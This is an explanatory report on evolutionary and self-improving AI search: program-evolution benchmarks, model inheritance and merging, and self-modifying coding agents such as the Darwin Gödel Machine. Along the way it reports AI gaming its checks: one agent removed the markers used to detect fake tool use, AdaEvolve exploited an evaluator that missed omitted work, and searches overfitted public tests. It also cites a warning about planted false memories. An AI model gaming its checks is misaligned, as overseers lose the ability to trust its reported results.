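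Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Two of the researchers had worked at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and they adjusted its settings in its favour because the defaults weren't competitive. Outside mathematics, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs per problem.

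Sequential sampling is an odd case for this report's definitions because it produces cumulative change with hardly any cumulative selection. Programs that crash have no descendants, but among those that run, the score has no effect on which ones become parents. In the Price equation, any gain in later rounds comes almost entirely from the transmission term, meaning that the model improves on the examples it reads. This seems to help a little, since sequential sampling did better than independent sampling on four problems, worse on two and equally well on three.

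Changing the problem helped more than changing the search. One of the nine problems asks for the lowest possible bound in a question about functions and their Fourier transforms. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 by adjusting a few coefficients of a polynomial, and AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the comparison got that down to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials and let the programs adjust more coefficients. All three methods now reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. (Existing systems don't make such changes to the problem themselves, which limits how much novelty they can produce.)

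The prompt also affects results. ShinkaEvolve reached its record circle packing in all three runs with its standard prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three runs without the hints. If only one system received such hints, a comparison would therefore measure the effect of the hints as well as the search.

This study includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because the runs were expensive, and single runs can be misleading. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on several tasks. One was the Heilbronn problem, placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On this task, AdaEvolve was ahead if each method got one run, but EvoX was ahead if each got 40 and kept the best.

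They also found no general rule for dividing a budget between longer runs and more fresh starts. On a tenth of the full budget for a task about scheduling language-model servers, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds each.

The other objection is that a $20 budget is very small. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much larger, and the table of standard deviations suggests that sampling should fall behind as budgets grow. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger budgets, and cite a later study in which a very simple evolutionary method rivalled AlphaEvolve at proving theorems, for hundreds of dollars per experiment. But that method is still evolutionary, so its success is evidence against complicated searches and little evidence about cumulative selection.

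### Keeping only the best program

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, test cumulative selection separately from the elaborate machinery around it. Their search stores only one program. The model generates 64 or 512 edited versions of it, the best version replaces it if it scores at least as well, and the process repeats. For comparison, the same model makes the same number of edits but always starts from the original program, so the two searches differ only in whether gains accumulate.

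Cumulative search clearly did better on circle packing. Using a fairly small open model, it took 14 rounds and under five hours to beat the best published packing, though by less than a hundred-millionth. It also found the best result on a problem of Paul Erdős's about overlapping functions, improving on AlphaEvolve's, but the comparison method came fairly close. On the third problem, about sums and differences of whole numbers, the methods tied at about 95 per cent of AlphaEvolve's score. This was partly because the starting program searched only among numbers below 250, while the best known solutions use numbers that can run into the millions.

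Beck and colleagues then tested features of the larger systems on the Erdős problem, adding them one at a time. They tried drawing parents from several top programs, deliberately choosing dissimilar ones, showing the model several programs at once, and breeding separate subpopulations. None of these gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse.

This seems to conflict with Lange and colleagues' finding that hill climbing on the circles soon stalls. The size of the rounds may explain the difference, because a search that tries 512 different edits before committing to one is less likely to get stuck than one that follows each small improvement as it comes. Archives and islands may still help on problems with longer or more roundabout paths than these, like the paths through harmful mutations in Avida.

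### Counting tokens

Most comparisons let each method generate the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that this favours evolution. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and they largely determine what a search costs. Each program from an evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains earlier programs and grows during the run. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. For the same number of tokens, independent sampling should therefore get almost six times as many attempts.

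The researchers reanalysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, giving 15 pairs of method and task. At equal cost, evolution beat sampling by 5 per cent or less in 11 pairs and was slightly behind in one. It won by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem.

| Task | Evolution's lead, same number of programs | Evolution's lead, same number of tokens | Gain from the last doubling of independent samples |
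|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% | 1.37% |
| Broadcasting data cheaply | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% | 0.00% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% | 0.44% |
| Scheduling language-model servers | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |

The figures for transactions exclude an invalid result in which AdaEvolve seemed to do five times as well as sampling. Its top-scoring program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator didn't detect the omission. When Oved and colleagues required programs to schedule every transaction, AdaEvolve's lead fell to 2 per cent.

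They conclude that evolution's advantage is often "an accounting artifact", but the table only partly supports this. Evolution's average lead fell from 9 per cent to 7 when they switched to counting tokens, so most of the leads were small either way. This is about what we would expect from independent draws, since going from 1,000 draws to 6,000 raises the expected best only from 3.2 standard deviations above the mean to 3.7.

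A small percentage can also understate an improvement. On circle packing, a 4 per cent lead over a score of about 2.53 is roughly the difference between a simple five-by-five grid with one extra circle (2.541) and the best packing anyone has found. Searches on problems like this are meant to find those last few per cent.

The comparison also stopped at the number of independent samples the researchers had, so it used only about a fifth of the data from the evolutionary runs. By then sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, while the evolutionary runs were still improving, so Oved and colleagues treat their margins as lower bounds. The results also varied by model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they were similar on the two mathematical tasks, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by 53 to 59 per cent on the broadcasting task, where the two methods had been roughly level before.

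### What the lineages contain

A final score doesn't show how a search reached it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected complete records of 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs, of 100 rounds each, used four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX) and five language models on 16 mathematical and programming tasks.

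The winning programs had short lineages, with a median of six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. Most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner.

Even a short lineage can add a lot. In the idealized example with normal distributions, 100 independent draws gain 2.5 standard deviations, while five rounds of 20 draws gain about 9.3. Natural selection also discards most variants, so dead branches alone don't show that a search has failed to accumulate anything.

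About 30 per cent of the lines of code added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five rounds before. This happened with every system and every model, and the share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Restoring a line can be useful, since the deletion may have been a mistake. But much of the editing in these searches reversed earlier changes, whereas the simple version of Dawkins's program never loses a correct character.

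Late progress on the mathematical tasks often came only from choosing better numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their numerical settings with Bayesian optimization, a standard method, for 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the entire run. In one Heilbronn run, the search had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. The tuning started from programs that earlier rounds had produced, so generations mattered in these runs, but fewer were needed than the search used.

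The most useful edits, which brought in an outside software library, had 3.6 times the usual odds of raising the score, but there were only 104 of them among more than 10,000 programs. The switch to a library's optimization routine in the OpenEvolve search for circle packings was an edit of this kind. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings.

Some of the accumulated improvement was overfitting to the public tests. The contest problems have public scores, which guide the search, and private ones, which decide the real ranking. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs on the private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, raising the public score but not the private one. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points even though its public score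 had gone up.

### Where many generations pay

In these comparisons, evolution does best on problems where a good solution can keep improving and a fresh attempt rarely comes close to it. Oved and colleagues explain the Heilbronn results this way. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. With 64 programs per run, prompting alone gained little after the first few programs, while evolution was still improving at the end. The comparison measured effort in programs rather than tokens, which somewhat favored evolution.

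The clearest case is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In Gideoni and colleagues' comparison, both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, whereas AlphaEvolve had reached 593. Evolution alone doesn't explain the gap, because ShinkaEvolve also uses it and scored lower than the simple methods. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, and nobody has published results for independent sampling with the same resources.

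The record has since risen to 604, and this time the steps are public. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents with different owners submit solutions to open problems and can download and discuss one another's best work. An arrangement of spheres is either valid or not, so scoring validity alone would leave no intermediate steps to build on. The site therefore scores the total overlap between spheres, which gives credit to nearly valid arrangements.

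Agents trying to fit 594 spheres first got stuck at a total overlap of 0.156, and several of them made tiny improvements to the same arrangement. Another agent then found a different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119, which others reduced by many orders of magnitude. One of them noticed that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole numbers, rounded them, and got an exact solution. The same technique worked for up to 600 spheres. Those solutions shared a core of 496 spheres, and building on that core led to an arrangement of 604.

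This is cumulative in the same way as Dawkins's program, with partial credit at each step. It's less clear how much of it was selection, since the agents read each other's explanations and chose what to build on. There was no control group of agents working alone, but it's hard to imagine independent attempts producing the final arrangement, because the useful clue was a pattern in solutions that other agents had already found.

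In September 2026, Yang, Zhao and colleagues used a system of AI agents to improve the kissing number records in 19 different dimensions (*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*). In dimension 25, the system started from a known arrangement of 197,579 spheres, shifted a layer of 552 as a block, and made room for one more.

A strong enough model can also solve many problems without generations. In October 2026 OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A reasoning model can try an idea, find the flaw and start again before it answers, so one attempt may involve some accumulation, unlike a single random string. But most of these results needed no archive or population. The remaining nine-tenths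 of the problems would be a good test of whether an evolutionary search with the same model could add anything.

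## Inheritance: what is copied, by whom and from how many parents

The agents that raised the kissing number record built on one another's arrangements. An animal, by contrast, gets its genes only from its parents, and what it learns during its life doesn't change the genes it passes on. AI systems can inherit several kinds of material from any number of parents, including parents that better systems replaced long ago.

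### What passes to the next generation

In most of the searches described so far, offspring inherit program text. Text is easy to copy and inspect, but, as *AGAR* (2026) points out, information about which lineages are productive is only implicit in the make-up of the population. A child program also has no record of the edits that failed in its ancestors unless the prompt supplies it. This may be one reason so many edits in the EvoTrace runs restored lines that an earlier edit had deleted.

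Agents and models can inherit other material too.

| Material | What it contains | How it usually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | Code that a computer can run | A language model edits it |
| Prompt | Written instructions for a model | A model rewrites it after reading what went wrong |
| Memory | Notes and records from earlier tasks | The agent adds to it while working |
| Skill | A folder of instructions, scripts and other files | An agent revises it or combines parts of several |
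| Adapter | A small set of weights added to a frozen model | Further training |
| Full weights | All the numbers in a neural network | Further training, or averaging with another model |

Skills are easy to recombine because they are stored in separate files. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), an agent searches its ancestors' skill folders and selects parts to reuse. *EvoSkill-S1* (2026) evolves several banks of skills separately and then fuses them, without changing the model that uses them.

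*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole trained model as the organism and its training as development, like the growth of an embryo. Selection then acts on finished models, which developers copy, fine-tune (train further for a particular use) or abandon. A new model can also descend from an old one by distillation, which is training on the old model's output.

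Models that learn from their predecessors' output lose information. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) trained a network to draw 30 kinds of handwritten digit, trained a fresh copy on its drawings, and repeated this for 15 generations. By the end, the network drew only one kind. This is genetic drift, in which each generation learns from a finite sample of the last one's output and rare items drop out by chance. Mixing in 10 per cent real digits each time preserved all 30 kinds.

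In Gilestro's mathematical model, the number of real examples matters more than their share. If m real examples enter each generation and are a small minority of the training data, the lineage keeps about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity. One example preserves two-thirds and ten preserve 95 per cent, however large the training set. Preserving rare skills takes many more, because a skill that appears in one in 10,000 real examples has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000.

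### Inheriting what a parent learned

A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built up at work. Inheritance of such acquired characteristics is called Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *Instrumental succession* contrasts it with Darwinian inheritance, which excludes them. Learning can still influence Darwinian evolution through the Baldwin effect. If a learned behaviour helps animals survive, selection favours genes that make it easier to learn, and the behaviour may eventually become instinctive.

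AI systems can skip this detour. In one of Gilestro's experiments, each language model started with its parent's adapter, trained it on a new skill and passed the result on. Searches over program text are less clearly Lamarckian, because most programs learn nothing while they run. The edits made between generations are guided variation, but they don't pass on anything the parent acquired. AlphaEvolve's search mode comes closer, since each new program receives the best construction that earlier programs found, although that construction is more like inherited property than an inherited trait.

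*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much Lamarckian inheritance speeds up adaptation. In each generation the weather is, say, wet or dry, and only individuals that prepared for it reproduce. A lineage grows fastest when the share of its members that prepare for wet weather equals the chance of wet weather. Suppose this chance rises permanently from 50 to 80 per cent. Almost all individuals still prepare for wet weather with a probability of 50 per cent, but one in a million already does so with a probability of 80 per cent.

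With Darwinian inheritance these tendencies are fixed, so the better lineage has to displace the other. Its average advantage in logarithmic growth per generation is

Δ = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

At that rate, the better lineage takes about 72 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. With Lamarckian inheritance, the other lineages also learn, and each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap. If λ is 0.1, they close half the gap in seven generations, however rare the better lineage was at the start.

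Learning also weakens selection. The better lineage loses its advantage as the others catch up, so in this example it typically grows only from one in a million to about three in a million. Nearly all the adaptation comes from learning. But the model assumes that learning always moves behaviour in the right direction.

Real agents can also acquire faults and pass them on as easily as improvements. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that false memories an attacker plants in one generation may influence later generations. Agents also tend to store more information about their users than they need, so a descendant can inherit private details about the users of all its ancestors.

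### Who does the copying

A living cell has to contain the machinery that copies it. A circle-packing program contains no such machinery because the search copies it, so selection can't improve how the program reproduces.

The programs in Avida copy themselves one instruction at a time, and random mutations introduce changes. The computer scientist Lee Spector gave programs more control over reproduction in what he called autoconstructive evolution. His programs are written in a language called Push, which has a separate stack for each type of data, including code. Whatever is left on the code stack when a program finishes becomes its child. A program can therefore copy itself exactly, copy only part of itself or build something quite different. Its offspring can inherit its way of reproducing, so the source of variation also evolves.

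Self-copying systems can also work without a score. The cells in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* have no objective and spread by copying themselves across a grid. In most runs where cells had a limited budget, they died regularly and their descendants kept the population going for 1,000 generations. In one long run without a budget, the grid filled up, and few cells died or formed after that. An archive avoids this problem because old programs take up very little space.

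The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine are an intermediate case. The parent writes the changes that produce the child, but an outer program chooses the parents, tests the children and stores them.

### Averaging two parents

Developers can merge models by averaging their weights or adapters. Gilestro compares this to blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory on the grounds that blending would halve a rare useful trait at every cross, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten crosses. Geneticists later resolved this objection by showing that a gene is passed on whole or not at all. Averaging weights brings the problem back, because if only one of four parents has learned something, the merged model contains that change at a quarter of its strength.

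Merging can still work. Gilestro trained three specialist adapters, each on a different family of puzzles, and merged them. On easy puzzles, with a model of 7 billion parameters, the merged model scored 87 per cent and the best specialist 81. On hard puzzles, the averaged model and the best specialist both scored 41 per cent, while keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one raised the score to 50.

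Language models could still be merged after training separately for a long time, but not when they had learned conflicting behaviors. When two models had learned to sort lists in opposite orders, the merged model did worse than either parent on the questions where the parents' training conflicted. Models that specialized in unrelated skills merged better the longer they had trained apart.

In a longer experiment, three lineages each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Lineages that never merged reached about 80 per cent accuracy. Those that merged with a living relative every generation fell from 65 to 27 per cent, while those that merged with their own ancestor from three generations back reached 66 per cent. The ancestor lacked the newest skills but had no conflicting behaviours. In a search with an archive, any stored ancestor could serve as a merge partner.

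### Sharing between lineages

Bacteria can take in genes from neighbours that aren't their parents, a process called horizontal gene transfer. LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) describes it as a quick but risky way to gain new traits, because foreign genes can disrupt the cell.

AI systems can share more freely than bacteria. A bacterium receives pieces of DNA, whereas an agent can read another agent's entire code and a record of its mistakes, then adapt an idea to its own design. Methods also spread between companies whose models have no common ancestor.

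Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, tested whether sharing helps. Their system evolves the tools and workflow around a language model and leaves the model itself alone. In each round, it chooses the two agents in its archive with the highest values of

success rate × √novelty

where novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets solved by its four nearest neighbours. Each of the two contributes its past code changes and its attempt at a task it failed, including the log and the result. Both agents read all of this, and each then edits its own code to produce a child.

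For comparison, the researchers ran a search modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which each agent sees only its own records. The two searches produced the same number of agents.

| | Shared experience | Isolated lineages |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 88.3% | 68.3% |
| Key tools in the best agent, out of nine | 8 | 5 |
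| Ancestors of the best agent | 17 | 9 |

The isolated search also discovered the four tools its best agent lacked, but they stayed in other branches. Sharing also sped up repairs. When the researchers broke an agent's code, agents with a partner fixed it in 1.4 rounds on average, while isolated agents took 5. This is to be expected, because the partner was a relative without the bug.

The gaps are large, but sharing between lineages may not explain all of them. Each agent in a pair reads two sets of records instead of one, and a second set from its own history might also have helped. Learning from two parents also automatically raises the number of ancestors. The scores seem to come from single runs, which cost about $13,000 each on SWE-bench. A score of 56.7 per cent is impossible on that benchmark's 500 tasks but matches 34 out of 60, so the two best agents may not have taken the same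 test.

*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) reports mixed results for agents that copy and revise one another's skills. With one of its two language models, 83 per cent of the skills in final use had an ancestor that one agent had copied from another and then revised. But these skills had gone through no more revisions than those of agents working alone (3.5 on average, against 3.7). Sharing also meant that the skills in use traced back to fewer original discoveries.

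### Two million models

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models and build on other people's. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million of its models and traced their family trees. One model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations, and some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep. The researchers treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA.

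Related models had more similar metadata than random pairs, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation wouldn't produce this pattern. Suppose a model has ten traits and two children, each with two traits changed at random. Each child differs from the parent in two traits, but the children usually differ from each other in three or four. If both children have the same two changes, they match each other and still differ from the parent.

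Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. Licences differed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, and 84 per cent of those changes fitted a single ordering, roughly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Random changes would have fitted any such ordering only about half the time. Child models tended to drop languages other than English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

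Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures, such as demand for products in English. Such pressures may explain why developers make the changes, but a difference between parent and child belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term. Evidence of selection would be, for example, that models with permissive licences have more descendants. Some of the resemblance between siblings may also come from shared software, since about 30 per cent of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. The study compared labels and documentation, so it doesn't show how the models' weights or abilities changed. It also left merged models out of the family comparisons, partly because they were rare.

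### Does mixing weaken selection?

Boudry and Friederich argue that the evolution of AI becomes less Darwinian when developers copy improvements from one lineage to another. In the standard Darwinian case, traits pass only from parents to offspring, and lineages form a tree with separate branches. Copying between lineages joins the branches, and natural selection "loses traction".

This is right if copying is fast and complete. Suppose one of ten agents finds a better tool and the other nine adopt it before any of them reproduces. All ten then have the tool, so selection cannot favor one agent over another for having it, and the whole improvement counts as transmission. The same happens in Lo and Zhao's model, where the better lineage stays rare because the others learn. Averaging whole models also removes the differences that selection acts on.

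Mixing doesn't have to go this far. Bacteria exchange genes often, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and still adapt quickly to antibiotics. A cell that receives an intact resistance gene survives the drug and passes the gene to its descendants. Selection acts on the gene even though it has a different history from the rest of the genome. Sex mixes genes far more thoroughly. After ten generations, a descendant has on average less than a thousandth of a given ancestor's genome, yet animals are among the clearest cases of natural selection.

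So mixing can make lineages hard to distinguish without stopping adaptation, provided that useful parts stay intact and the population still varies. In Group-Evolving Agents, a tool can spread this way even when an agent's lineage is unclear. Mixing does make a lineage less likely to build up traits that benefit only itself, because other lineages can copy them. Bacteria don't show what happens when mixing is extreme, because a bacterium still gets most of its genes from its parent cell, whereas an agent could replace most of its code in one step.

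Sharing also lets a part spread without helping the agents that carry it, much as the t haplotype does in mice. A skill with a persuasive description might be copied widely even if it made agents slightly worse at their work, as long as the evaluator didn't detect the decline.

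## Self-directed improvement and how it differs from selection

Self-directed improvement is change that an agent makes to itself or its successor because it expects the change to help. In Group-Evolving Agents, for example, an agent reads a record of its failures and edits its own code to try to prevent them. Natural selection involves no such expectation. But most agents that rewrite themselves also belong to a population that a program scores and selects from, so a rising score can come from self-directed improvement, selection, or both.

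### Four tests

Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the source of a change make it for a predicted effect?
2. Would the process still work if it couldn't discard many failures?
3. Who sets the criterion of success?
4. Does the process also change how it makes changes?

The transmission term of the Price equation, which is the average gain made in copying, quantifies the effects of prediction and failures. Suppose a search makes 20 edited copies of a program in each round. With random edits, one copy gains a point and the other 19 lose 0.2 each. The average change is (1 − 3.8)/20 = −0.14, so the program would get worse if the search kept every copy. Keeping only the best copy adds 1.14, for a net gain of 1. Now suppose an engineer makes the edits, and each has an 80 per cent chance of gaining a point and a 20 per cent chance of losing 0.2. The average change is +0.76, so the program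 would improve on average even if the engineer kept every edit.

A process can improve without discarding failures if its changes are beneficial on average. Predictions can be useful even when this isn't true, as long as they lead to better changes than random ones. If a chemist's edits make a molecule worse by 0.05 on average and random edits make it worse by 0.14, the chemist's predictions help, but improvement still depends on selection. Drug development works roughly like this. Chemists have reasons for every compound they propose, yet about nine in ten of those that enter clinical trials never become medicines.

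Changes can be good on average without anyone having predicted their effects. Because of past selection, repeated DNA in Barnett and colleagues' bacteria made one useful kind of mutation about 10,000 times as frequent. To tell whether a prediction was involved, one has to look at how the change came about. A language model usually writes a plan before it edits, which helps with this, although the plan may not be what determined the edit.

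The other two questions are about the "self" in self-directed improvement. An engineer who redesigns a bridge predicts the effects of the changes and wastes few attempts, but the bridge hasn't improved itself.

| | Predicted effect? | Works without many failures? | Who sets the criterion? | Changes its own method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | No | Nobody | Slightly, as when mutation rates evolve |
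| Dog breeding | For the choice of parents, but not for the mutations | No | The breeder | The breeder can, but the dogs can't |
| Engineer designing a bridge | Yes | Mostly | The client and the building code | Yes, with new theory and tools |
| Scientist testing hypotheses | Yes | Often not | The scientist chooses the question but not the result | Yes, with new instruments and statistics |
| Agent that rewrites its own code | Yes, judging by its plans | Not so far | The people who run it | In part |

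A breeder who mates two fast greyhounds is also making a prediction, but uses it to choose which animals reproduce. The breeder's foresight therefore belongs to the selection term of the Price equation, whereas an engineer's foresight belongs to the transmission term.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, add that the change has to last. They describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights of its language model and Σ is its scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model). An agent improves itself when signals from its own activity lead to a lasting change in θ or Σ, so notes that vanish when a task ends don't count.

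EURISKO, an example from their history of the field, shows why the criterion matters. Douglas Lenat built the program in the early 1980s, and it could rewrite its own rules of thumb for solving problems. It seemed to be improving itself, but its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. The user therefore did much of the selecting among the variations that EURISKO produced.

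### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change helps. It would therefore never need to discard failed versions of itself, as natural selection discards failed variants.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. Its code also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, whatever it knows about its environment, and a utility function. Typically the utility is the expected total of all rewards r from now until the end of the machine's life at time T:

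u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The searcher generates pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof, looking for a proof that running the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code unchanged. Once the searcher finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

"Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing the search. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected total to 12, but by waiting the machine would probably find a better rewrite and end up with 15. The first rewrite then fails the test, even if the present code would earn only 10 without further changes. This is why Schmidhuber could prove that every change the machine accepts is the best one available, given its axioms and initial search method. The machine can't get stuck on a local optimum as a hill climber does.

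The Gödel machine has to ignore any helpful change that it can't prove helpful. Gödel's theorem guarantees that there will be some, since any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The problem is worse in practice, because no known axioms describe a language model well enough to prove whether a change to a coding agent would help. Zhang and colleagues point out that even the benefit of a tool for running tests, which seems bound to help, depends on how the model was trained and what the task is. Schmidhuber says that people can't do much either when no proof exists, but this is too pessimistic, since engineers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but couldn't prove to be improvements.

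In theory, the machine easily passes three of the tests. It predicts every effect, it never runs a failed version, and it can rewrite its own method of changing. However, its designers set the criterion, and the machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement scores higher under the existing one. It also still uses trial and error, but on proofs instead of programs. The proof searcher tries one method of proof after another and discards nearly all of them.

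Schmidhuber had earlier worked on the success-story algorithm, which needs no proofs. A program modifies itself freely, and at certain checkpoints it undoes any series of changes that hasn't raised its long-term rate of reward, so selection happens within a single lineage.

### Trial in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing and keeps many lineages at once. It begins with one coding agent, made of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats four steps 80 times:

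1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test results, propose one new feature and write that feature into its own code.
3. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
4. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

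The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot. The original agent could only view or replace a whole file, but later agents had given themselves tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best, which amounts to a small round of selection inside the agent.

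The improvements weren't tied to one model. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, close to the result of evolving on Polyglot itself. Transfer was weaker for the agent that evolved on Polyglot, which improved on SWE-bench only from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

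Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, are relevant to the tests. In the first, the starting agent wrote every change, so later agents could get better at the tasks, but this didn't affect how the system made changes. Scores rose at first and soon levelled off, which suggests that part of the full system's progress came from agents becoming better at editing agents. The second ablation removed the archive, so every agent descended from the latest one that still worked, and a single bad change handicapped every agent after it. In the full system, the best agent's lineage twice included a child that scored lower than its parent.

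The Darwin Gödel Machine combines self-directed improvement with selection. Its agents make each change for a stated reason, but enough changes fail that the system needs an archive and 80 attempts, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. People choose the benchmark, and the agents can't edit the archive or the rule that picks parents. An agent can still raise its score in ways people didn't intend, and one did so by removing the markers used to detect fake tool use.

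### Judging an agent by its descendants

The system's design assumes that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing each agent's benchmark score in a finished run with the best score that any of its descendants reached. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The paper also tested SICA, the system from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), in which an agent edits its own code without the Darwin Gödel Machine's kind of archive search. Its correlations were 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot.

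Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, whose term "clade" means an ancestor and all its descendants. It rates an agent by the share of tests passed across its whole clade. Suppose each agent takes 20 tests. Agent A passes 10 and its two children pass 8 and 6, while agent B passes 8 and its children pass 11 and 13. A scores higher than B, but A's clade passes 24 of 60 tests and B's passes 32. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually have B or one of its descendants make the next change. The choice is partly random, so clades with few tests so far still get a turn.

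This rating predicted the success of later descendants with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, after the researchers excluded test results that would have revealed the answer. Both figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, a much smaller advantage over SICA (0.44) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (0.41).

The idea is close to biological fitness, which also depends on descendants, although biologists count them while the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores their performance. It is even closer to the selection among lineages in Barnett and colleagues' experiment, which favoured bacteria that could readily evolve again.

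All three systems then started from the same agent and had 800 test evaluations each.

| | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | Repeated errors | 25.4% | 572 CPU-hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 CPU-hours | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

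The lead on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60. The saving in time is more convincing, but some of it is unrelated to clades and arises because the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents one task at a time, can abandon a poor one early, and creates new agents while others are still being tested. In a run with 8,000 evaluations, it raised an agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent on the full set of 500 tasks. With a stronger model, that agent solved 57.3 per cent of a related benchmark, about the same as the best officially checked human-designed agent (56.7 per cent).

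Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew exactly how good the best agent in each clade would turn out to be could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that each self-modification uses the same amount of resources, and that proofs use none. But the resources needed for proofs are a large part of why the Gödel machine is impractical. The real system also has only a rough estimate of how good each clade's best agent will be, and the theorem does not show how accurate that estimate is.

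### Making the method of change editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents write their own edits, but a fixed routine, which people designed for coding, selects what each agent works on based on the test results. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this routine editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself.

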